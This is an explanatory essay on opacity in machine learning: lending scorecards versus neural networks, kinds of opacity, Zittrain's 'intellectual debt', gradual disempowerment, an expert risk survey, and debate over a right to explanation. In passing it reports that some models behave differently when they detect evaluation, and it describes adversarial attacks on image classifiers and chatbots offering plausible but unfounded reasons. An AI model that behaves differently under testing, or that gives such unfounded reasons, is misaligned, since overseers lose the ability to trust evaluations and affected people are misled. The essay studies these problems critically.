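# Relying on machine-learning results that people cannot explain: opacity, biased data and corporate control

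## What it means to act on a result nobody can explain

Machine learning is a way of programming a computer by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules. Banks use it to estimate who will repay a loan, doctors to help with diagnosis, and judges in some countries to estimate which defendants would be dangerous on bail. Often the person who acts on the result cannot say why the system produced it. Researchers call this opacity. A system is opaque to someone who cannot explain its results, whether because its owner keeps it secret, because that person lacks the skill to read it, or because the computation is too complicated to follow. The extreme case is the black-box model, where people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other.

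Lenders faced a version of this problem long before anyone applied AI to credit. Durand (1941), in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, compared samples of good and bad consumer loans to see which facts about a borrower distinguished them. Women were better risks than men, which puzzled several credit executives. He also combined these facts into rating formulae that worked better than any single fact. He conceded that the theory behind the formulae and the methods for deriving them were "too complex to be understandable to any but trained mathematicians".

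### How a model learns

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers. To fit one for lending, a developer (the party that builds the model) takes a set of old loans and lists what the lender knew when it made each loan and whether the borrower repaid. That outcome is the target label, which the model learns to predict. The computer starts with arbitrary numbers, calculates each old borrower's chance of default, and measures how far these predictions are from the actual outcomes.

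A common measure, the logistic loss, penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Say the model put a borrower's chance of default at 12%. If she repaid, the penalty is −ln(0.88), or about 0.13. If she defaulted, it is −ln(0.12), or about 2.1. The computer adds up the penalties over all the loans, adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

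The result comes without a reason because nobody put one in. The only test for keeping a number is whether it lowers the total, and why anyone defaulted plays no part in that test. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the kind of model, the learning procedure and the examples, but do not normally choose the final values of the numbers.

### One loan, decided twice

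Some fitted models are still easy to read. Lenders have long used points systems, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes a finance writer who finds them attractive "because it's so easy to explain and use". Here is one with invented points and three factors, all of which Durand found to separate good loans from bad.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two years in present job | 3 |
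| Has a bank account | 2 |
| Down payment of at least a fifth of the price | 2 |

If S is the total, the chance of default is 1/(1 + e^(S/2)). That gives 50% for no points, 27% for 2, 18% for 3, 12% for 4, 8% for 5 and 3% for the full 7.

Suppose a woman wants to buy a car on credit. She has been in her job for eight months, has a bank account, and offers a quarter of the price up front. She scores 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, which means a 12% chance of default. The lender turns her down because its limit is 10%.

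She can see exactly what happened. The missing three points are for time in the job, and in sixteen months, if nothing else changes, she will have 7 points and a 3% risk. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, a paper on fitting such scores by computer, note that people can often work out what would change a result without even a calculator. She can also catch a mistake, for instance if a clerk typed eight months for eight years. And she can object to the factors themselves. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) prints a points system, fitted to credit-card records and right about 80% of the time on new cases, in which being female adds points towards a prediction of default. Anyone who reads the card can spot that line and ask what it is doing there. (It also runs the opposite way from what Durand found, which ought to make a lender nervous about treating either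 pattern as a fact about women.)

Researchers call a model this simple interpretable. The lender could instead make the same decision with a large neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of small calculations, each feeding the next, and contains billions of fitted numbers. The lender wouldn't need such a network for three factors, but would use it to process the whole file, including years of bank transactions and the wording of the application. The developer fits the network as before, by reducing a total penalty. The network outputs 12%, and the lender turns the applicant down.

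Even if the lender printed every number for her, she would not learn how the model reached its decision. Reading just one billion of them, at one a second, would take her about 32 years, and no single number stands for her time in the job. The numbers also interact, so even someone who knows all their values can hardly predict what changing one would do. The builders have nearly the same difficulty. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), experts with the code, the data and the fitted numbers may find it difficult or impossible to say how these combine into a decision.

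So she has no list of reasons and no dependable advice about what to change, and nobody can easily tell whether a typing error, or her sex, tipped the result. The lender can still experiment. It can alter her file to show two years in the job and run the network again. If the answer flips, the lender learns that time in the job mattered to her result. But this only shows the effect of one change for one applicant, and the file contains thousands of things to alter, alone and in combination. Even so, the network's 12% may well be a more accurate estimate than the card's.

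### Three kinds of opacity, three remedies

In a 2016 paper that much of the later literature builds on, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The distinction matters because fixing one source does not fix the others.

Deliberate secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. If the three-factor card is kept secret, it is opaque to the applicant, even though the sum is easy. The remedy is disclosure, required by law if the owner refuses. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *The Tyranny of Data?*, suggest legislation that pushes decision-makers towards open-source systems, while admitting that companies and governments have strong interests in resisting it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it, but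 trade-secret protection prevents them from doing so.

People may also be unable to understand a result because they lack technical skill. Durand published his formulae in 1941, but by his own account a loan officer without mathematical training could not have followed how he arrived at them. Lepri and colleagues propose addressing this problem with better teaching of computational thinking and independent experts to advise the people affected by such decisions.

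Opacity also comes from the mismatch between high-dimensional computation and human reasoning. A network combines thousands of quantities at once, in ways that have no names, while a person reasons with a few factors at a time. More education will not fix this, since experts cannot follow the computation either. Lepri and colleagues recommend using models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests building systems that also generate explanations, and predicts that these will help with the skill gap as well, though not with secrecy.

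It is easy to choose the wrong remedy for opacity. A law that forces a bank to publish a model's billion fitted numbers does not help a loan applicant understand the bank's decision. A statistics course does not give her access to a model the bank keeps secret, and an interpretable model is no use to her if the bank will not show it to her.

Real cases mix these kinds of opacity. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that the decision-maker chooses which kind of model to use, so it also controls how much complexity it can hide behind. They add that even when nobody can follow a model's computation, its owner can disclose what data went into it and what objective the developers set. That seems right, so "it's a black box" is at best a partial answer to a request for information. Rost identifies a problem that Burrell's list does not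 cover. Some recent models detect that evaluators are testing them and behave differently as a result, so even an evaluator with full access to the fitted numbers may be unable to tell what the model will do in ordinary use.

### Predicting, explaining, understanding, justifying

The refused applicant's 12% is a prediction, and it is a good one if about 12 in 100 applicants with that figure go on to default. A lender can check this by counting defaults, without knowing why the system gave that figure. A system's reliability is how often its results are right under stated conditions.

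An explanation of a rejected applicant's result identifies what produced it, such as too little time in her job. Understanding the system is broader, because someone who understands it can say how it will treat applicants unlike any in the old records and where it is likely to go wrong. A justification gives the reasons why it is right to refuse her, which is usually what people want when they ask why. Müller (2025) uses the case of a rejected credit-card application in *Deep opacity and AI* to argue that an applicant who asks for a reason wants the grounds for the decision as well as its causes.

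A person can have an explanation for a result without having a justification for acting on it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes a points system from 1928 for predicting whether prisoners would violate parole. It added to a man's predicted risk if he was a "recent immigrant". He could have seen exactly why his score was high, but that explanation does nothing to justify keeping him in prison.

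A readable model also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands what it models. Liu and colleagues fitted two scorecards to the same records of patients having breast biopsies. On new cases, each card ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one about 85% of the time. But the cards disagree about a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion and none of the other features on either card. One subtracts two points for the oval shape and puts her risk of cancer at 23%. The other doesn't count the shape, adds a point for being over 45, and puts her risk at 35%. She can follow the arithmetic on both cards and still not know which figure to believe.

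*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, rather than by complexity or opacity in themselves. If she is right, an opaque model with strong supporting evidence could teach people more than a transparent one without it. The claim is controversial, and because it concerns understanding the world, it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why she was refused.

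*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a system's finished formula from the opacity of the learning that produced it. Engineers might one day trace how a network got from this applicant's file to 12% and still not know why the learning produced that formula rather than another.

Three familiar cases show how the four come apart outside lending.

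An experienced doctor may order a scan because a patient "doesn't look right". Her prediction is possibly a good one, but nobody knows how good unless someone has tracked how often her hunches are right. She can't explain it fully, because she can't list the cues she responded to. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mainly about soldiers, argues that good judgment is often hard to write down as rules and that this is a strength of human decision-makers. Human decisions can therefore be opaque too. The doctor can still justify the scan to some extent, since it carries little risk, a missed illness could be fatal, and she will answer for the choice. A colleague can also question her, and she may change her mind.

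When a drug works in trials but no pharmacologist knows how, doctors can use the trials to predict how many patients will improve. Nobody can say for certain why one particular patient got better, since she might have recovered anyway. But a doctor can still justify prescribing the drug, because its benefits outweighed its harms among similar patients. A decision can therefore be justified even when nobody can explain the process behind it, at least when the evidence is that good and the patient resembles the people in the trial.

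A chatbot can make opacity harder to notice because it offers a reason when asked. Suppose the applicant asks the bank's chatbot why the bank refused her, and it replies that her employment history is too short. The chatbot is itself a neural network, and it produced that reply piece by piece, as it produces all its text. If a separate network made the lending decision, the chatbot may have had no information about how that network reached it. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate process produces after the fact, and it may or may not match what happened. Fluent wording is not evidence either way, but a plausible reason may stop her from asking for the real one. Someone can test the reason by changing the employment history in her file and seeing whether the refusal goes away.

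### Opaque to whom?

Zednik takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys the idea that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person does not know the things that would explain its behaviour. The claim that nobody can explain a system is therefore strong, and it is often false.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation for a result. In shallow opacity, the bank could find out why the system refused the applicant but does not tell her. In standard opacity, the bank's own experts do not know why. In deep opacity, they could not find out however hard they tried. The applicant cannot tell which kind she faces, since all she gets is a letter, but in the shallow case a phone call from a determined regulator might be enough to get her an answer.

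*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) examines a loan decision and finds that each party needs to know something different. The developer wants to see the model's inner workings in order to improve it. At the bank, which deploys the model, the clerk who enters the application needs to know little beyond what the fields mean, while the manager who set the 10% limit needs to know how far to trust a result of 12%. The applicant wants to challenge the decision or learn what would change it. These wishes can conflict, because a bank may fear that an applicant who understands the score too well will game it.

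An overseer such as a financial regulator may understand less about the network than the developer does, but with access to many decisions it can count errors and compare how the system treats different groups, which no single applicant can do. Rost observes that a regulator can also order a system shut down without understanding its internal design. More thorough checks may take too long. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, replacing the old version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

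The public doesn't see the individual files and has to judge the arrangement as a whole. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that when people cannot tell why a system acted, even accurate outcomes look arbitrary. It draws on research into how people respond to authority, which found that they accept decisions more readily, even unfavorable ones, when they get an explanation they can follow. That finding concerns what people will accept, and a smooth explanation might lead them to accept a bad decision too.

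People who agree on these distinctions still disagree about when acting on an unexplained result is dangerous. Some think a society must understand the answers it relies on, while others think decision-makers owe reasons to the people they affect. Some think tested reliability is enough, and others think the real problem is corporate secrecy and ownership.

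## The view that society must understand the answers it relies on

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the best-known version of this view in a 2019 essay. He argues that people who use an answer without knowing why it is right take on "intellectual debt", because they benefit now and leave the explanation for later. *Intellectual Debt*, a notice of the essay from his own research centre, the Berkman Klein Center, describes its subject as "the dangers of AI working too well". Zittrain worries about such systems even when they work, not only when they fail.

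He adapted the term from software engineers, who use "technical debt" to describe a hasty change that saves time but makes a system harder to understand. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software. Millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments, and the bank spent days working out what had gone wrong and replaying transactions in the right order.

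### How the debt builds up

Zittrain starts from the fact that people can find an answer before they can explain it. Drug companies have long tested substances on mice and kept the ones that worked. The maker of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, wrote in the leaflet that its mechanism was unknown. Machine learning finds answers in much the same way, by keeping whatever numbers fit the data. Zittrain worries that the method now works in almost any field with enough records.

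When people get an answer without an explanation, they use it straight away, and usually they are right to. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. But even when each of these decisions makes sense by itself, a society can come to rely on many answers it doesn't understand without anyone having decided that it should.

An explanation may come long after people start relying on a result, or never. Zittrain's example is aspirin, which chemists made in 1897 but which he says scientists didn't explain until 1995. The pharmacologist John Vane found the main part of the answer in 1971, but doctors had prescribed the drug for some seventy years by then. Zittrain expects the problem to be worse with machine learning, because the most useful data often belong to companies, which may be content with a prediction that works. The academics who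 would most like to find the theory can't examine the model and may not know it exists.

This is the least supported step in the argument. Zittrain gives examples of explanations that came slowly, but he doesn't count how often explanations eventually arrive. He also grants that a successful drug can prompt research into how it works. A successful model might prompt similar research.

In the meantime, faults are hard to see. In 2017 MIT students altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that people saw no change, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. The classifier's excellent record on ordinary photographs did not reveal this weakness. Zittrain reasons that a system with a recognizable theory of cats, involving whiskers and ears, would be harder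 to fool, or would at least make mistakes that a person might make. Researchers have used similar tricks to reverse the diagnoses of skin-lesion classifiers, and Zittrain sees a motive for real attacks because a false diagnosis can trigger an insurance payment.

People can also manipulate a readable model. An applicant who has seen the three-factor loan card knows which fact to lie about, but the lender knows too and can ask for proof of her employment dates. Google had no comparable way to know which pixels to protect from tampering.

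The gap grows further when systems respond to one another's outputs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that a copy of a book on fly genetics was on sale at Amazon for $1.7 million. Two sellers were using formulas based on each other's prices. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059% of the first one's. Each full round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

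Neither seller needed machine learning for this. Each could have explained its own formula in a sentence, but neither was watching what the two formulas did together. The example supports Zittrain's claim that debt can build up between systems, where no one is responsible for it. It also means that making every model interpretable would not solve the problem.

Checking the combinations is hard because their number grows so fast. Zittrain compares them to drugs that patients take together. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations if larger groups are included. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, now raise the same difficulty across companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise between different organizations' agents,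 beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. The report is a framework for thinking about such failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

### When the answers are right

Zittrain compares machine learning at its best to a Magic 8-Ball, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase, except that the answers seem consistently right. That consistency is part of the problem, because people stop checking a system that keeps being right. An organization that trusts it will eventually reassign the staff who used to do the work. If they also lose the skill, the debt becomes harder to repay.

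A theory can also help people foresee when a model's results will become unreliable. Suppose a town has a model that predicts floods very accurately from years of river readings. A hydrologist who understands that the forest upstream slows the water will suspect the predictions once logging begins, while a town that relies only on the model's good record won't learn of the problem until the next flood. Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift, which means that the cases a model is used on differ from the cases it was trained on.

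That example still ends in a failure, only a later one. Zittrain's most distinctive worry applies even when nothing fails. He imagines home insurance whose price changes by the hour as the insurer predicts new risks in a neighbourhood. The predictions are accurate, but the householder can't follow them, so she gets an AI of her own. She saves money by taking its advice to stay at home that day, but she no longer knows why she is doing it, and neither does anyone else.

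People who mainly want cheap insurance may not think she is worse off. Zittrain does, because he values people's ability to make sense of the world they live in and to act on their own view of it. Greater accuracy would not resolve his objection, so he disagrees with people who ask only for tested reliability.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues broadened this worry into a political one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to the summary in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), they argue that power is spread as widely as it is today partly because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human work, thought and consent. As AI replaces these, people may lose the checks that come with being needed, such as withholding their labour, taking their business elsewhere or voting.

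Suppose a ministry wants to cut off benefits to people who are entitled to them. If it needs several thousand clerks to process the refusals, some will object, a few will talk to journalists, and the rest might strike. A minister who knows this has a reason to behave better. If software processes the claims instead, the minister loses that reason, even if the software makes no errors and nobody intended to weaken the clerks.

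Researchers may one day discover why a model works, which would clear the intellectual debt Zittrain describes, but no explanation would repair the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even if the ministry published a perfectly clear account of its software, the clerks would still have no work to withhold. Understanding the software would help the public see what was happening to it, but the public would also need a way to make the ministry stop.

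The argument depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy and government, because workers would keep their leverage if AI only made them faster. It also assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need those people, and less because of law, habit or conviction. That assumption is disputable, since governments pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they will never need again, although those people can vote and have working children who vote too.

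Oil offers a rough test, since a government with enough oil revenue can manage without much tax from its citizens. Many such governments are unresponsive and repressive. Norway's is neither, probably because the country was a stable democracy long before it found oil. So losing one form of dependence on citizens need not ruin institutions that are already strong. But even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers and clerks, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which states might not need them.

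One reason people might let this happen while they still had the power to prevent it is competition. A company or country that keeps its human staff so that they retain influence may lose to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to go along with a change that all of them might prefer to avoid. Nobody has evidence that settles how strong this pressure will be.

### Aspirin and refrigerators

People have always depended on things they don't understand, and this has usually gone well. Few refrigerator owners could explain how the machine keeps food cold. A critic may ask why, if that is harmless, relying on a neural network should be different.

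Defenders of Zittrain can reply that somebody understands the refrigerator. Its owner can ask a repairer, who can ask the manufacturer, whose engineers know how it works. A society can understand a machine in this way though few of its members do. With a neural network, even the developer's own engineers may be unable to explain how it reaches its results.

This reply is mostly convincing, but it overstates how well people understand ordinary technology. Many banks still run on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach, and the people who wrote them have often retired. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent hundreds of millions of dollars to replace its old systems. Still, people wrote those programs as instructions, so a patient engineer can work out what they do, which may not be possible with a neural network.

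Drugs are a harder case for Zittrain, because for decades nobody anywhere could explain how aspirin worked. His defenders have to say that trials and slow adoption limited the risk. A new drug takes years to reach the market, and its molecule stays the same afterwards. Developers can run trials of their models too, but they can also release a model to every customer in a day, and frequent retraining soon makes a trial's results out of date.

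Medicine's safeguards are imperfect, however. Doctors often discover harmful combinations of drugs only after the drugs are on sale and patients have fallen ill. As a precedent, medicine shows a society that carried a good deal of intellectual debt and sometimes suffered for it, but kept watching for harm and could withdraw a product that caused it.

Zittrain's proposals are compatible with that. He wants a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, and a way for researchers to examine the hidden data and algorithms behind those in wide public use, but he doesn't ask people to stop using such answers. He would start with models that make predictions about people's health and leave alone one that invents pizza recipes.

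### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study that offers some evidence of how seriously specialists take these concerns. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds, and members see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. This panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Members rated 24 risks from AI, but judged severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise.

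For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The severity score is the average of the levels, weighted by the points. In an example from *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart by the research team MIT FutureTech, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, for a severity score of 2.55.

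One of the 24 risks was "lack of transparency or interpretability", and 163 panellists claimed expertise on it, more than on any other. It was not among the five risks rated most severe, so it scored no higher than 3.44, the lowest score in that group, which went to false information. It was also not among the five risks panellists most often named as top concerns, where the lowest share was 21.6% of the panel. Yet the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even if governments and companies took practical steps against them.

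That 5% may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

We can learn little about Zittrain's main worry even from the order, because the study defined lack of transparency by its bad effects, including mistrust, uncorrected errors and trouble holding anyone responsible for harm. Under that definition, a system that was always right but never explained would hardly count as lacking transparency.

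"Overreliance and unsafe use" comes closer. It ranked eighth when all the panellists picked the three risks that concerned them most, but only twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that panellists may have worried more about risks outside their own field, or that they cared about harms the severity scale did not fully capture. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not lost knowledge or skill. Five years is also a short time in which to judge the effects of relying on something unexplained, given that aspirin went unexplained for seventy. But the low rating may just mean that overreliance is common and mostly mild.

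The panellists' written comments are more informative than the scores. One described generative AI as "nearly accurate so the stakeholders lose their sense of suspicion", which is very close to Zittrain's point. Another, writing on the loss of human agency, cited gradual disempowerment as a reason for keeping their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with mitigation. A third blamed black-box AI for the crashes of Boeing aircraft. This is wrong, at least if it refers to the two 737 Max crashes, because the software pushed the nose down by following a rule that engineers had written. Zittrain uses the same crashes as an example of technical debt.

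One panellist denied that a lack of transparency is "a risk with meaningful societal implications in itself". On this view its harms belong under other headings, such as discrimination or unreliable systems, and opacity only contributes to them. That is a fair way to classify the harms, but reducing opacity may still help prevent them. The real disagreement is about cases where opacity leads to none of these harms. The panellist would count no harm in those cases, while Zittrain would still object that people were relying on answers they did not understand.

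## The view that people are owed reasons

Zittrain worries that society will lose track of why its answers are right. Some philosophers instead start with one person who has lost out from a decision, and ask what the decision-maker owes her. Eliminating society's intellectual debt might not help her, because researchers could work out why a lending model succeeds without anyone telling her why the bank turned her down.

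The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) gives the best-known defence of a right to be given reasons in *The Right to Explanation*. She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and finally execute without ever telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, and he can't show that the arrest was a mistake. Vredenburgh thinks many people now face a milder version of this.

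### Vredenburgh's argument

She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Because such a limit is a burden, she requires it to protect an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, to do so better than the alternatives, and to impose only a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to those who decide about them and to find their way through the rules.
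2. Opaque institutions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it, and other kinds of information do not protect it as well.
4. Decision-makers can give these explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

She limits the first premise to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid. A diner can walk out of a bad restaurant, but few people can manage without work, credit or the courts. These institutions include private companies that control goods people need.

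The threat in the second premise predates machine learning. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, applicants received notices refusing them for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which signature was missing. Vredenburgh says her argument applies to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because people can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation of it. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint based on that result alone.

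Vredenburgh points out that Behm's father was a lawyer. Most applicants would not have known that "red" was worth complaining about. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is a doubtful way to use credit scores. She needs the employer's reasons before she can challenge them. That seems right, though the story also suggests that most people would need legal help as well.

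### What the bank would have to tell her

The car buyer whom the bank turned down had been in her job for eight months and had a 12% risk of default. Vredenburgh would give her different information depending on what she wants to do.

To correct a mistake, she needs the rule and the reasons for it, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. The bank might tell her that it refuses anyone above 10%, and that it counts a short time in a job against her because people who have just changed jobs default more often. She could reply that she has been in her job for eight years and the clerk typed the number wrong. Or she could accept the facts and dispute the reasoning, perhaps by pointing out that she left her last job for a safer one.

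An applicant who wants to do better next time needs a causal explanation. Vredenburgh would have the bank explain the rules it applies and what generally enables people to repay loans, rather than how the model handled this applicant's file. The difference matters when an input is only a sign of what the bank cares about. Someone who knew only that having a bank account earns points on the three-factor card could open one and leave it empty, without becoming any more likely to repay.

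The applicant may also want a say in the rules before the bank or its regulator settles them. American agencies already publish their reasons for a proposed rule when they ask for public comments. Without those reasons, most people would have little useful to say.

None of this requires the bank to trace a calculation through a billion numbers. Vredenburgh asks for a description of the general rules that connect inputs to results. For a neural network, she suggests that experts build a simpler model that imitates it, and check on new cases that the two agree. (Rudin's interpretable models would avoid the need for an imitation.)

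She takes seriously the worry that this won't work at a reasonable cost. A general rule may be cheap to provide but too vague for the applicant to use, while an explanation tailored to each applicant may cost more than any bank could afford. She proposes pairing general rules with experts who would help borrowers for free, as caseworkers help welfare claimants. An expert who sees hundreds of refusals can also spot patterns that no single applicant could.

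An Australian welfare scheme shows how knowing a system's general rule can help people contest its decisions. The government's system looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six. The system would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, and would send her a debt notice. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without learning how the system had processed their own files. But the fault lay in one simple calculation, and a neural network may have no comparable step that anyone could publicize.

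Vredenburgh accepts that some systems cannot be explained even roughly. She would forbid an institution to use a system whose rules people have no chance to understand when the stakes are high and the institution imposes harms or withholds something they are entitled to. When it provides benefits, such as one job among many, she would allow vaguer explanations. As evidence that the burden is bearable, she points to existing law. American lenders, for example, must already give specific reasons for refusing credit, a duty that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as still in force.

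### Trust and agency

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how customers consent to the use of their data. When a company asks a customer for consent, it can't tell her everything it will do with her data, because machine learning can lead to uses that nobody planned. Her consent is therefore incomplete, and she has to trust the company with the rest. Kim and Routledge argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards supports that trust in a way nothing else does. On their view, anyone who takes informed consent seriously must also accept a right to later explanations. A customer could use these explanations to seek redress after a harm or to decide whether to withdraw.

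Kim and Routledge discuss a couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband's credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, said it did not consider gender. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but this rather supports their case, because a specific explanation could have settled a reasonable suspicion much sooner.

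The trust argument also covers targeted advertising, where Vredenburgh's argument would hardly apply because nobody refuses the customer anything. The trust argument is weaker when people never consented, as with Josef K., who gave the police no data and signed no terms. Explanations are also probably not the only way to support this kind of trust, since regular inspections by an independent auditor might reassure many customers more.

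The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham base the claim that people are owed reasons on autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own values. Part of their argument is practical, because knowing the reason for a decision helps a person respond to it. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company had confused her with a woman of the same name who faced a drug charge. At least ten other companies also had wrong information about her. Once she knew why she had lost the job, she could at least warn the next employer.

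But they think people also have a claim to understand what has happened to them when they can do nothing about it. Carmen Arroyo wanted to bring her severely injured son home to her apartment. A screening program reported, without giving details, that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the building's manager refused him. He had never been convicted of a crime. By the time his mother learned the reason, it was too late to help. On Vredenburgh's account, it is hard to say why she should still be told, because the explanation would not help her put her case. The autonomy account implies that she should be told, because making sense of such an event is part of running one's own life. Zittrain's householder, who stays at home without knowing why, could make a similar complaint.

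This makes the claim very broad, since algorithms now affect most parts of life. Rubel, Castro and Pham reply that other considerations can outweigh the claim, and that a person who only wants to understand her situation often needs just a few plain facts.

### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They say the phrase "right to an explanation" is used to mean several different things, and they examine the most plausible versions. These include a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that those who hold power must justify it on grounds that all citizens could accept. They think each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way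 of getting what people want than some alternative.

The car buyer's case gives an idea of how strong this is. Suppose she wants to know whether the bank marked her down for being a woman. An explanation of her own refusal would not help her much, but a regulator can find out by comparing thousands of decisions. If she suspects a typing error, she needs to see her file, not the model's reasoning. If she wants to know how the network got to 12%, perhaps nobody can tell her.

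The public-reason version is no stronger if what citizens need is a justification. A welfare agency can defend its use of a model by stating the model's purpose, its error rates and the law that permits its use, without knowing how the model works. Most applicants would not read a general description of the whole system, and an auditor would learn more from test results.

Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for a decision because it is automated. Governments already base many policies on social and natural science that few citizens could follow. For example, a planning authority might stop a man from building on his land because a simulation puts it in a flood zone, and few people think the authority owes him an explanation of the hydrology.

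Vredenburgh's defenders can reasonably reply that the landowner can see the map, learn the rule, and hire a surveyor to show that his plot is higher than the map suggests. She asks roughly the same of the bank. The charge of a double standard works against people who demand to know the inner workings of every model, but she doesn't demand that, and she wants human institutions to give reasons too.

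The objection that explanations are often the wrong tool is harder to answer. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Nobody knows how rare they are, and a low count would prove little, because errors that only an explanation can reveal stay hidden when nobody gives one. Rarity may not matter much either, since the right to a defence lawyer is worth having even though most people never need one.

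Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, would make reasons easier to give. They tell the applicant what change would have altered the result, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if her income were $5,000 higher. A computer can generate them without anyone examining the model's inner workings. But Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find them an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. The computer looks for a small change that flips the result. If a slightly larger down payment would do that, the bank tells her so, and she saves for one she didn't need because she never learns that her file lists eight months in her job instead of eight years.

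### When nobody knows the criteria in advance

Cordasco and Véliz raised a different objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026. They start from Vredenburgh's own premise about self-advocacy and argue that an explanation serves it only if it is true to how the decision was made and someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker cannot set the criteria beforehand and has to discover them.

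A committee choosing the first director of a new research institute can't list in advance what would make someone good at a job that nobody has done. Its members learn this partly by meeting the candidates, one of whom may persuade them to value something they had not thought of. If they had to give every rejected candidate a full explanation that an outsider could verify, they would be tempted to count publications and years of experience, which are easy to check, and they might well appoint someone worse. Cordasco and Véliz think that AI systems face the same kind of trade-off. If they are right, a general duty to give full explanations would make decisions worse, and the interest in self-advocacy can't justify it alone. They accept that decision-makers sometimes owe such explanations anyway, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

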